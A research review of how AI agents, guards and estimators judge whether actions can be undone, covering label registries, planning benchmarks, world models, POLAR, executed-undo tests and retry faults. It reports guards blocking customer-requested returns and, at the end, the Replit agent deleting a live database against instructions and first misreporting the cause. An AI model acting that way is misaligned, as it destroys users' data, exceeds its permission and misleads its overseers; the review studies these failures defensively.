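Sufi, the only reviewer, rated nine tools interactively, one of them after an AI recommendation. An AI proposed ratings for another 139, and he approved them in batches. He left two payment tools unrated because there was too little evidence about how they worked. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher (less reversible) and six were lower.

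| Draft class | Rated | Same | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2, compensable | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The two sets of ratings mostly agree at the ends of the scale and disagree in the middle. Only one of the 31 "restorable" tools kept its class, while fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4.

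The overall match of 51% also depends on the sample, in which the middle classes make up a much larger share of tools than they do in the registry. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match to about 74%. Most of that comes from tools that only read data, and excluding them lowers the weighted match to about 60%.

Neither set of labels is ground truth. An AI helped write the draft and an AI proposed most of the ratings, so the comparison is largely between two AI-assisted opinions. The review can't establish whether the 67 higher ratings are false alarms from overly cautious proposals or corrections to an overly lenient draft. Waghmare and Sufi trace some of the differences to assumptions, such as whether to count things that might go wrong. The AI was wrong in at least one case, where it rated a browser search tool as having no effect because it missed an option that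 writes the results to a file.

### Labels that come with the tools

Tool developers often supply hints about their tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to AI agents, lets them mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or "open-world", meaning that it deals with things outside a closed system. A model may receive these hints along with a tool's documentation, so errors in them could carry over into its answer. The protocol warns against relying on hints from an untrusted source.

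Waghmare and Sufi used fixed rules, without a language model, to translate the hints into their classes. A read-only tool becomes R0 and any other open-world tool becomes R4. Of the remaining tools, destructive ones become R3 and the rest R1. No combination of hints gives R2, because no hint covers refunds or any other compensation.

The comparison was possible for 481 tools. The hints matched the draft registry for 363 of them, gave a less reversible class for 85, and gave a more reversible class for 33. Most of the matches were easy ones, with 280 for tools that only read data. Among the 178 tools that the registry lists as having some effect, the hints matched for 83, or 47%.

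The important difference for a user is whether the agent stops to ask. If it asks before using any tool in class R2 or above, the hints and the registry lead to different behaviour for 61 tools. With the hints, the agent would ask about 41 tools that the registry classes as safe to use without asking, and would use 20 tools without asking when the registry requires approval. Ten of those 20 are irreversible according to the registry but have the hint "read-only". These would be the most worrying cases if the registry's labels are correct, but the labels are still drafts.

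### Ratings of what deployed agents do

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API and had its language model, Claude, classify them. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

To classify a call, Claude had the tool's name and arguments as well as the call's context, which Anthropic describes as including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Claude could also choose an answer such as "not inferable". But it couldn't observe what happened outside the API, and the classifications don't distinguish real actions from tests, so an email to a customer might have gone to a simulated one.

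Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting customers' data, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. The post describes the check on human involvement in most detail. When Claude classified a call as having no human involved, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. This check doesn't show how often Claude is right about reversibility. The post refers readers to an appendix for its definitions and validation, and gives no error rate for the 0.8%.

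Small error rates could change that figure a lot. If Claude catches 60% of the irreversible calls and wrongly flags one reversible call in 200, the true share would be about 0.5%, and most of the flagged calls would be reversible. If it catches half of the irreversible calls and wrongly flags one reversible call in 1,000, the true share would be 1.4%.

Even when few calls are irreversible, a fairly high share of tasks can include one. If an agent makes 50 calls per task and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of its tasks will include at least one irreversible call. The real share is probably lower because such calls tend to cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service. The sample also gives extra weight to tasks with many calls, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where many changes are easy to undo.

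In a later study of Claude Code, Anthropic had a better way to check a model's labels. The model classified each session from its transcript, and the researchers compared its labels with automatic records of whether lines of code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had such changes. This check wouldn't work for reversibility, because the records don't show whether anyone could have changed a line back.

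## Language models and other estimators on the same tasks

Researchers have tested language models against people's labels for phone apps, and a safety filter for a simulated car against a numerical solution. The two tests share no actions, so their scores can't show which approach is better. No published study seems to have run a language model and a precedence or reachability estimator on the same actions and compared both with a known answer. Several studies make part of this comparison, but in each, either the question or the score differs from what a user would want to know about reversibility.

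### Planning puzzles with provable answers

In planning research, a fact is reachable from a given state if it can ever become true from that state. Whether a fact is reachable is a more general question than whether an action can be undone. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) contains reachability questions about 13 small worlds, such as one with a ferry that carries one car at a time. The researchers described each world in a formal language, which let planning software work out the correct answers, and then turned the questions into English.

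The software can easily prove a "yes" answer by running some actions and picking a fact that holds at the end. To prove a "no", it has to rule out every possible sequence of actions, which is very hard in general, so Kokel and colleagues used cases with simple proofs. One proof assumes that actions never use anything up. A fact that can't be reached under that assumption can't be reached at all. This method misses some real dead ends. For example, a van with fuel for two trips can't make three, but the method doesn't detect this because it assumes that driving uses no fuel. The "no" questions therefore tend to leave out the less obvious impossibilities, which users most need to be warned about.

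On yes/no questions, where guessing scores 50%, GPT-4o scored 79% on reachability but only 58% on action reachability (whether the agent could ever perform a particular action). OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 87% and 73%.

Six of the other models scored exactly 53.08% on reachability, which is 69 questions out of 130. The identical scores suggest that these models gave the same answer to every question. The accuracy figures don't show whether that answer was "unreachable", which would make every error a false alarm, or "reachable", which would make every error a false assurance.

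Kokel and colleagues then trained a small model, Granite-code 8B, on questions from eight of the worlds and tested it on new questions from those worlds and from the other five. The table shows accuracy on yes/no questions.

| Model | Reachability, familiar worlds | Reachability, new worlds | Action reachability, familiar worlds | Action reachability, new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-code 8B, untrained, with worked examples | 52.5% | 52.0% | 56.3% | 60.0% |
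| Granite-code 8B after training | 97.5% | 82.0% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Best of the untrained models on that task | 87.5% | 88.0% | 65.8% | 77.5% |

Training made a small model nearly perfect on familiar worlds, but on new ones it was not clearly better than the best large model. With ten questions per world, the gap between 82% and 88% is only three questions. The gaps were larger on multiple-choice questions. On reachability in new worlds, the trained model scored 56% and the best untrained model 82%, but on action reachability the trained model led 70% to 57.5%. The bottom row also slightly favors the untrained models, because it uses the best untrained score on each task.

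The trained model learned from questions that planning software had already answered, and an agent's log doesn't contain such answers. The table therefore compares only language models, with and without extra training, and a precedence estimator might do better or worse than either. Testing one would be fairly easy, because the researchers built the benchmark by generating 1,000 plans for each problem and random runs from the states along them, which is the kind of data a precedence estimator learns from.

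*ACPBench* also includes a task that resembles checking an undo command. The model reads a sequence of actions and decides whether it would work and reach the goal. GPT-4o chose the correct answer out of four 54% of the time and o1-preview 63%, but they scored 90% and 96% on predicting the result of a single action. *ProRAC* (2025) reports scores separately for each world and finds a similar pattern. GPT-4o predicted the results of single actions correctly 80–100% of the time in each of six worlds, but scored 40% or less on judging whole sequences in four of them. Each of those percentages seems to be based on only ten questions. A model may therefore correctly predict what a deletion does and still misjudge whether a five-step recovery would work.

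These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do much better. Researchers have since moved to a harder version of the benchmark. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses 1,040 of its questions, including 130 on state reachability and 130 on action reachability. Models answer directly, reason first, or keep notes in files as they search for a path. The paper compares amounts of reasoning and still has no estimator trained on transitions.

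### Predicting what an action will do

To judge whether an action can be undone, a model needs to know what the action changes. *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (2024) claims that GPT-4 and similar models can reliably state what an action requires and what it achieves. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, found a much weaker ability on web pages. They gave four models a page and an action, and asked which of two pages would come next. The wrong option was a similar-looking page from the same session. On average, the models were right 54.75% of the time, barely better than guessing.

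The two results are compatible. A model can correctly predict that "Cancel order" buttons usually cancel orders but fail to predict what a particular shop will display after the click. Both kinds of prediction matter for judging reversibility, because whether a cancellation is free often depends on the shop.

Chae and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, as a world model on about 14,000 recorded steps from simulated websites. It learned to describe what each action changed, such as an updated price. An agent proposed several actions, the world model predicted their results, and another model picked the action whose result looked best. They compared this setup with others on 200 tasks.

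| Prediction available when choosing an action | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 36 (18.0%) |
| From GPT-4o mini, with two worked examples but no training | 35 (17.5%) |
| From the trained model, describing only the changes | 44 (22.0%) |
| From the same small model, trained to write out the whole page | 29 (14.5%) |

The untrained predictions were of no use. The trained ones helped a little, but eight extra tasks out of 200 could easily be luck. The researchers open with an agent buying a non-refundable flight, but they counted completed tasks and didn't check whether the predictions identified irreversible actions. Completed tasks don't measure this, because an agent can solve a task after an unrecoverable mistake or fail without making one.

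In 42% of the 50 wrong predictions examined, the trained model had made up something that wouldn't be there, such as a product the shop didn't sell. An invented refund link or "undo" button would wrongly suggest that an action could be undone.

Later work on websites mostly compares one way of using or training a world model with another. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) describes an agent that uses GPT-4o to simulate websites, emphasizing good decisions over faithful simulation. In *RLVR-World* (2025), web agents did significantly better when their world model was trained with reinforcement learning than when it only imitated recorded examples. Both versions of the *RLVR-World* model were trained on transitions, so the comparison doesn't test an untrained model.

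The largest effort for terminals is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team. It describes world models trained on more than 10 million records of agents interacting with seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and phones. A judge scored predictions from these models and from leading general-purpose models against what really happened, and the team reports that its own models did significantly better. This is the right kind of comparison between trained and general-purpose models, but an independent test would be stronger evidence because the team built both the models and the benchmark.

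A terminal world model predicts what appears on the screen, so even perfect predictions wouldn't show that it can tell whether a command can be undone. When `rm notes.txt` succeeds, it prints nothing whether or not Git has a copy of the file, so the correct prediction is the same in both cases.

Such a model could be more useful if it also simulated the undo. After the simulated deletion, the model would predict the output of `git restore notes.txt`. If Git doesn't track the file, the real command gives an error, and a good model would predict one. If the file had uncommitted edits, the command succeeds silently but does not recover them. To reveal the loss, the simulation would have to display the file before the deletion and after the restore. Nobody in these studies seems to have tried this.

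*MLE-World* (2026) suggests that explicitly asking a model for important facts helps. Its world model predicts the terminal output of machine-learning programs before they run. Making the model also fill in separate fields, such as the type of error, raised its agreement with the real output from 59.4% to 62.8%. This result does not concern reversibility, but a field for "what would restore the earlier state" would be easy to add.

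### POLAR's search for undo steps

*POLAR* uses neither a language model nor a trained estimator when deciding. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down in advance how the change can be undone, using five relations. The examples below come from a simulated airline's customer-service tools. The score *w*, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the entry.

| Relation | Meaning | Score | Example |
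|---|---|---|---|
| `inverse_of` | Another tool exactly undoes this one | *w* | None for the airline |
| `bounded_reversibility` | The tool can undo its own effect while a condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the bags on a booking |
| `compensates` | A further action makes up for the effect at a cost | *w* × (1 − loss) | Changing flights and paying the price difference |
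| `irreversibly_consumes` | The tool uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
| `external_side_effect` | The effect reaches somebody outside the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate |

The airline has no exact inverses because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number. The developers therefore count cancellation as compensable.

When an agent proposes a call that would change something, the program looks up the current state of the database and searches the relations for a sequence of steps that would undo the call. The sequence σ gets the score of its weakest step *u*:

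$$\phi_{\text{POLAR}}(\sigma)=\min_{u\in\sigma}\phi(u)$$

If the program finds no complete sequence, or the score is below 0.80, it blocks the call and replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal.

Suppose an undo needs two steps, a compensating one with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, and an exact one with a confidence of 1. The first scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and the second scores 1. The sequence takes the lowest score, 0.855, and the program allows the call. If the call also sends an email, the score drops to 0. Taking the lowest score is sensible for emails but strange for long sequences. Ten steps that each score 0.9 get 0.9 overall, although ten independent steps with a 90% chance of success each would all succeed only 35% of the time. So the score can't be read as a probability of recovery, and the developers don't claim it is.

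The threshold matters a lot in some settings. Among the airline decisions that the developers logged with at least one candidate undo, 100% passed at a threshold of 0.50, 36.6% at 0.80 and 17.6% at 0.85. In a separate set of runs, the 979 plans that passed the check had only four different scores. Two of these, 0.81 and 0.855, were for compensable actions, so at a threshold of 0.80 the agent takes those actions without asking the user. Under the five classes of Waghmare and Sufi, it would ask the user or draw on a pre-approved budget.

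*POLAR* does not carry out the undo sequence, which its developers describe as a hypothesis. Its errors therefore depend on what the person wrote. If a tool changes a booking and also emails the customer, but the person recorded only the change, the program can approve the call and give false assurance. If the person left out an undo relation, the program gives a false alarm.

### POLAR against a language-model critic

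The developers tested this on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They ran six small or mid-sized models as agents with no guard, with POLAR, with a simple registry of compensating actions, and with a GPT-4o mini critic that reviewed each call that would change something.

The paper's one-word reversibility prompt would have allowed a direct comparison of two reversibility judgments, but the developers call it a legacy prompt and say it did not produce the published scores. The critic they scored calls the model twice for each decision, receives the conversation so far, and blocks the action if either call fails with an error.

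They adapted it from a method in *InferAct* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024). In that method, a language model infers the agent's task from its actions, then checks whether finishing that task would give the user what they asked for. If a user wants blackout shades of 66 by 66 inches and the agent is about to buy custom-sized ones, the method raises an alert. It runs only before actions that the researchers had listed in advance as risky, such as clicking "Buy Now", so it never has to judge whether an action can be undone.

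The table averages the published rewards over the six agents.

| Domain | No guard | Critic | Compensation registry | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Shop | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Telecoms | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

On airline tasks, POLAR had a higher mean reward than the critic for all six agents, but none of these leads exceeds twice its standard error if the runs are treated as independent. The critic did better for five of the six agents on shop tasks and for five on telecoms tasks. The clearest differences were on shop tasks, where the critic led by 0.188 and 0.176 for the two strongest agents, more than three times the standard error.

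These results don't show which guard judges reversibility better, because the reward measures whether the agent completed the task. In the shop tasks, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered items, which its relations class as having an outside effect. With the agent GPT-OSS-120B, it blocked 150 returns and 103 exchanges, and the mean reward fell from 0.455 without a guard to 0.213. A return may well be hard to undo once the parcel is in the post, but blocking one that the customer asked for is unhelpful even if the label is accurate. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

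The airline results have the opposite problem, because a guard can gain reward there without judging anything. To see which relations mattered, the developers reran one agent, Qwen3-8B, with only exact inverses allowed. The airline has none, so the program refused nearly every call that would change something. Reward was 0.087 higher than with no guard, compared with 0.080 higher with the full set of relations. Each gain was measured against a separate rerun of the unguarded agent, and the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the two are practically equal. Refusing nearly everything could help if many airline tasks are best handled by changing nothing. The developers acknowledge that these results don't establish that searching for undo steps helps beyond making the agent more cautious.

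The comparison is also uneven because the rewards exclude runs that ended in an error. For one airline agent, Llama 3.1 8B, this removed 68 of the critic's 150 runs but only 38 of POLAR's. The critic used GPT-4o mini, which was a small model even in 2024, so its scores probably understate what a current model could do.

Asking the user for confirmation could avoid refusing legitimate returns. The developers built a version that does this, but they withheld the comparison because its archived rewards conflict with an earlier table. It is still unknown whether asking for confirmation would recover the losses in the shop.

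### When an accurate critic does harm

A better label might not have helped the agents either. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict, partway through a run, whether an agent would fail its task. On held-out tasks its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it scored a failing run as riskier than a successful one 94% of the time. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning.

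The effect depended heavily on the agent. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require looking up several facts, the best arrangement left GLM-4.7's success rate unchanged and lowered Qwen-3-8B's by about 2 points. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64.0% to 38.5%, although the critic ranked its runs nearly as well as the other agents' runs, with an AUROC of 0.90.

The arithmetic is simple. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without a critic, *r* the share of those that interventions rescue, and *d* the share of successes that they ruin. The change in success is

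$$\Delta=p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

In a trial on simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, and interventions rescued about 12% of its failures and ruined about 56% of its successes. The expected net gain is about 4.5 percentage points (10.7 gained minus 6.2 lost), because there were so few successes to ruin. For MiniMax-M2.1, the rate at which interventions ruined successes was about 7.3 times the rate at which they rescued failures. They could therefore help it only if it failed more than 88% of its tasks, and it failed 36% on HotPotQA.

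Most of the damage came in the first two steps of a run. An agent that already had the right answer would see its action undone, abandon the answer and start an unnecessary search, which set off more interventions. Vasudev and colleagues also tried intervening at random, as often as the critic did. With random interventions, Qwen-3-8B solved 49% of HotPotQA tasks, compared with 51% with the critic and 57% with neither. Even a perfect critic, one that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, would have added 4 to 8 points.

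This critic predicts task failure, and failing a question about Wikipedia articles is not irreversible. A reversibility guard that lowers success rates by 5 points might still be worth using if it prevents one serious loss, because success rates don't measure that benefit.

A judge would also raise many false alarms, though. Suppose a reversibility judge had an AUROC of 0.94, and 30 of 1,000 actions were irreversible. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 27 of the 30 would also flag about 174 of the 970 reversible actions, so only 13% of the warnings would be correct. If the agent stops and asks each time, the user would get about 200 questions to prevent 27 irreversible actions, which might be acceptable for bank transfers but not for edits to a draft. If the program instead undoes the action and makes the agent try again, as in these experiments,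 each of the 174 false alarms could derail a run that was going well.

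## Checking reversibility labels by carrying out the undo

Task success and people's opinions are only indirect evidence about reversibility. For many actions on a computer, a tester can get direct evidence by carrying out the action and its undo on a disposable copy. Several choices the tester makes can change the result of this executed-recovery test.

### Record, act, undo, compare

The test has four steps:

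1. Record the state, including anything the undo will need.
2. Take the action.
3. Carry out the undo.
4. Compare the new state with the record.

The first step matters because many actions destroy the information needed to reverse them. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that modify their own harness, the software around the model that holds its prompts, tools and settings. If a model raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, the new state contains only the 60, so undoing the change requires a record of the 30 made beforehand. The record must also show whether the setting existed before the change, because if it didn't, the correct undo is to delete it.

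The last step needs a rule about which differences count. An exact comparison would fail most successful undos, because timestamps and internal identifiers change. Sah and colleagues therefore put settings in a standard order, replace changeable identifiers with placeholders and compare files by their contents. These looser rules apply only to the parts of the harness listed as affected by the change, and everything else must match exactly.

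A model could leave an effect off that list, so the program also works out the effects from snapshots and a trace of the run. In a test, it caught every omission in 300 deliberately incomplete lists and raised no false alarms on 300 complete ones. It can still miss side effects that disappear before the final comparison, such as a temporary file that the undo creates and then deletes.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) compares five restored copies with the original run by continuing all six with the same fixed script. They must all finish in the same state with the same grade. This can reveal a hidden difference that affects a later step, but not one that the script never touches.

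### Git and SQLite

Waghmare and Sufi ran six tools for Git and the SQLite database in 16 scenarios. Two of the tools only read data. The 14 scenarios below cover the other four, along with each tool's draft class in the registry. A "guard" is a check that blocks the undo if someone else has made changes since the action.

| Action and class | Situation | Undo | Starting state restored? | Later work kept? |
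|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git commit, R1 (restorable) | Ordinary commit | Soft reset | Yes | No later work |
| | Merge pending | Soft reset | No, merge markers gone | No later work |
| | Colleague commits afterwards | Soft reset | No, removes the colleague's commit instead | No |
| | Same | Guard holds it back | No | Yes |
| Unstaging in Git, R3 (hard to recover) | All edits to the file staged | Stage again | Yes | No later work |
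| | Only some edits staged | Stage again | No, stages all of them | No later work |
| Creating a table, R2 (compensable) | Ordinary table | Drop the table | Yes | No later work |
| | Table with automatic numbering | Drop the table | No, an empty sequence table remains | No later work |
| | Somebody adds a row | Drop the table | Yes | No |
| | Same | Guard holds it back | No | Yes |
| Updating a row, R4 (irreversible) | Update has finished | `ROLLBACK` | No, the update is already permanent | No later work |
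| | Old value saved | Reverse update | Yes | No later work |
| | Old value saved, another row edited | Reverse update | No, the other row keeps its new value | Yes |
| | Old value saved, same row edited | Reverse update finds no match | No | Yes |

A soft reset undoes an ordinary commit by moving the branch back one commit and leaving the files and the staging area alone. During a merge, Git also keeps marker files that record which branch it is merging, and it deletes them once the user commits. The reset doesn't restore them. The files look right, but the next commit will have no link to the other branch, so Git may later try to merge the same changes again.

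The SQLite leftover is more trivial. Creating a table with the `AUTOINCREMENT` option makes SQLite also create an internal table to keep count, and dropping the new table leaves the internal one behind, empty. Most users would never notice, but the undo fails under a strict comparison.

### Later changes by other people

The table also shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can misjudge an undo. It would pass an undo that dropped the new table along with a colleague's row. When a colleague edited a different row, the reverse update restored the agent's row and kept the colleague's edit. This is the best possible outcome, but the comparison would fail it because the database no longer matches its starting state.

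Files have the same problem. Suppose an agent rewrites the first paragraph of a report, and a colleague then corrects the third. Restoring the agent's saved copy of the whole file brings back the original first paragraph but erases the correction. Waghmare and Sufi compared whole-file restoration with two more careful methods, using four versions of a text file with different characters and line endings. One method restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The other, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to remove only the agent's edit.

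| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Original restored, colleague's edit lost | Undo held back, both edits stay | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| Colleague edits the same line | Original restored, colleague's edit lost | Undo held back, both edits stay | Undo held back, both edits stay |

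All four versions gave the same result in every cell. In another 12 runs, no saved copy was available, so the system treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it.

It is better to compare the state after the undo with the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing and everyone else had done the same things. This resembles the inaction baseline of Krakovna and colleagues. That state is easy to compute when a script makes the colleague's edit, because the tester can run the script on a copy that the agent never touched. It is much harder to compute with real colleagues, whose edits may respond to the agent's.

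Snapshots restore a changed part of the system more reliably than undo programs that a model writes, but both often fail when the same part has since been changed again. Sah and colleagues compared the two on 300 tasks. When the later changes were to other parts of the harness, snapshots limited to the affected parts recovered all 300 tasks and the undo programs recovered 243. When the later changes were to the same part, the snapshots recovered 159 and the undo programs 131.

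An undo may also fail to reach copies that others made before it. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on a live server cluster after a faulty update had put several services on a bad version. One agent copied a service's bad version into a test release. About two seconds later, the other agent restored the services to the good version. Both agents reported success, but the test release still had the bad version. If the faulty update is the action and the repair is its undo, a check of only the repaired services would have passed.

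Lyu and colleagues' system notifies an agent when a value it has read changes, and lets the agent's language model decide whether the change affects its work. An agent using DeepSeek v4 flash, a budget model, misjudged this in 5% of trials. The system also makes every tool register an undo before it writes anything, so that the software can reverse and reapply changes made in the wrong order. For example, an agent undoes a new cluster configuration by reapplying the previous one.

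### Drafts in a closed browser tab

The reversibility label for closing a browser tab depends on details that the tool's name doesn't reveal. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into five kinds of local web page, closed the tab, and then reopened it with the browser's restore function to try to get the text back.

| How the page stores the draft | Chromium 158 | Firefox 160 | Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
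| Plain text box, no saving | Recovered | Recovered | Empty |
| Plain text box, saved for the browser session | Recovered | Recovered | Empty |
| Plain text box, saved locally after every change | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Plain text box, only the first edit saved | Recovered | Recovered | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, no saving | Empty | Empty | Empty |

How they reopened the page mattered as much as which browser they used. When they opened its address again instead, all three browsers recovered the full draft only if the page had saved every change. The page that saved only the first edit returned that edit, and the others were empty. Restarting Chromium or Firefox with the same user profile gave the same results for the text boxes, while restarting with a separate profile recovered nothing.

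Waghmare and Sufi ran 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, and got the same outcomes when they repeated them all. The difference between browsers may come from how they were tested, since Chromium and Firefox ran without a visible window and reopened tabs through a programming interface, while Safari ran on a desktop and used its History menu. The missing text might also still exist elsewhere on the computer.

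The registry rates closing a tab R3, hard to recover, and the AI-assisted reviewer rated it R4. Neither rating fits a plain text box in the tested Chromium, where reopening the tab restores the whole draft. But R1 would understate the risk for a rich-text editor in the same browser.

### What a label needs to specify

A reversibility label for a Git commit needs more detail than "restorable". The tests support a label such as "an agent with write access can restore the earlier state with a soft reset, provided that no merge was pending and nobody has committed since". Here "state" covers the branch tip, the staging area, the files and the merge markers, but not Git's private history. The label may become wrong if the context, the recovery method or what counts as the state changes.

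An AI helped draft the registry, so these experiments are a small check of AI-assisted labels against real undos. R1 was falsely reassuring for a commit during a merge. R4 was a false alarm for a database update whose old value had been saved, although the registry's classes are deliberately based on a tool's broadest effect, without assuming that anyone saves the old value. R2 was correct for the table with automatic numbering and slightly too cautious for an ordinary table.

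These results can't be turned into an error rate, because Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular claims. For the same reason, the share of Git and SQLite scenarios that returned to the starting state, five of 14, doesn't estimate the share of real actions that are recoverable. The tests covered only 16 kinds of situation, using made-up files on a local machine. Each Git and SQLite scenario had two versions of the text, and a repeat run gave identical results. Later edits always came one after another, so they didn't test what happens if a colleague saves a file while the undo is running.

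Their analysis of recorded agent runs gives a rough idea of how often the preconditions hold. Of 59 occasions when an agent added text to a file, 15 met the conditions for keeping a private copy, and a simulated restore worked in all 15. However, 14 of those 15 came from runs in which the benchmark included a planted attack, so the proportion is weak evidence about ordinary work.

### Undo programs written by a language model

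Sah and colleagues come closest to testing a language model's own beliefs about recovery. They gave the open model gpt-oss-120b 600 tasks that each required a change to the harness, and had it write a program to undo each change. They then ran each change and its undo from different starting states. To pass, the undo had to work in at least 19 of 20 ordinary states and at least 19 of 20 unusual ones, such as a harness that already contained a conflicting network connection.

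The model made a useful change in 478 tasks. Its undo passed for 281 of them and failed for 197, or 41%.

Most of the failed undos don't mean that the change was irreversible. The model had to write its undo in a small set of commands, which covered settings, prompts, tools and routing but not, for example, files or network connections. With these commands, a separate program with privileged access to the earlier state could undo only 48 of the 197 changes the model had failed to undo. With a larger set, it could undo 191. The researchers attribute the other six to the program's limits and don't treat them as proof that recovery was impossible. The model repaired 180 when given the larger set and up to four attempts with feedback.

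If we treat each undo program as a claim that the undo will work, the model was right 59% of the time. But it had no option to answer that a change couldn't be undone, and most of the changes it failed to undo seem to have been impossible to undo with the commands it had. Of the 329 changes that either the model or the privileged program could undo with the original commands, the model undid about 85% on its first attempt. This better measures its skill at writing undos, but it leaves out the cases in which it should have warned the user.

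The number of starting states in the test also matters. On 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues gave the model feedback from either two or 20 states, then checked the accepted undos on 100 hidden ones. With two states, the rate of false positives (undos that the test accepted but that failed the hidden check) was 16.8%. With 20, there were none, but the share of tasks that the method rescued fell from 49.7% to 35.0%. An undo had to work in all 20 states, so one that works 95% of the time would pass only 36% of the time. A strict test can therefore lead to a reversible action being labeled irreversible. For changes to event listeners, which run code when something happens, no undo passed in all 20 states, although 32 of 50 passed the hidden check.

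### Retries and duplicate effects in *UndoBench*

Before an agent can undo a payment that timed out, it has to find out whether the payment went through. *UndoBench*, by the same four researchers as *EvoUndo*, tests what happens when an outside system carries out a request but the confirmation never arrives. It mostly measures whether agents finish their tasks safely after such a fault, not whether they can restore an earlier state.

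The main experiment used 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or copying files between storage systems. It paired each run that had a fault with a fault-free run using the same random seed, to show whether the agent could do the task at all. Across 2,880 pairs, agents completed 83.54% of the fault-free runs. In the pairs where they did, they recovered from the fault 46.72% of the time, meaning they finished the task with no missing or duplicate effects.

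The 46.72% combines three recovery methods. The simplest, naive retry, resends the request up to three times after any error and recovered 42.77% of the time. It also caused a duplicate effect, such as charging a customer twice, in 53.33% of its trials.

These figures don't measure a model's judgment of reversibility, because the software around the model decides to retry. The models were also small: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. Naive retry did even worse with two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovering about 21% and 22% of the time. When the researchers made all 12 services recognize and ignore repeated requests, the newer models recovered 97.24% of the time, with no duplicates.

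Reversibility labels predicted recovery poorly in the main experiment. With naive retry, agents recovered 100% of the time on the one reversible workflow, 33% on the nine compensable ones and 48% on the two irreversible ones. All the successes on irreversible workflows came from the one that sends notifications to other software. The other, which pages a person on call, sent a duplicate page in every trial. These results depend mainly on whether the service or database blocks repeated requests. The experiment included only one reversible workflow, so the results are weak evidence about reversibility itself.

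Checking whether the request succeeded before retrying helps, but only if the agent can also repair what it finds. The researchers tested the two newer models on four workflows in which the fault struck halfway through a change. Retrying without checking never recovered the workflow. Checking first recovered it 25.89% of the time, and all of those successes came from a cloud deployment, where the agent could inspect the state and complete the remaining step. In the Git workflow, the agent could inspect the repository, but a leftover lock file blocked it.

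### The missing test of language-model labels

Four searches of a preprint archive found no study that asks a language model whether specific actions can be undone and then scores its answers by carrying out the undo. The searches didn't cover the wider web or the news, so such a study may exist. *EvoUndo* tests undo programs rather than labels, *POLAR* never runs the undo sequences it finds, and Zhai and colleagues use simulated tools that are already labeled.

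The Git and SQLite scenarios could be a starting point. A tester could describe each situation to a model, ask whether the proposed undo would work, and then run the undo. To count false assurances, the tester would also need actions that have no recovery path. The tester could create these, for example by deleting the only copy of a random string inside a sealed virtual machine and then wiping its disk. To show with 95% confidence that a model gives false assurance less than 5% of the time, the test would need at least 59 such actions, even if the model got every one right.

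## Claims that recovery is impossible or guaranteed

Some of the most detailed evidence of how AI agents misjudge recovery comes from people who lost data to an agent, or nearly did. Their accounts can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they leave out cases where a user believed an agent's false claim that data was gone, and cases where an agent deleted something on an unchecked belief that happened to be true. But they show what agents did and wrote in systems that people relied on, and in several cases somebody later found out whether recovery was possible.

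### The Replit agent and the "impossible" rollback

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes software from plain-English instructions. According to SaaStr, the business community he founded, the agent deleted a live database of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, although he had repeatedly told it to change nothing.

Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack points out, so the public record doesn't show whether the agent considered reversibility before it acted. Afterwards, the agent first reported that the database looked empty and that something must have cleared it since his last login. It later wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it had "panicked", according to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*.

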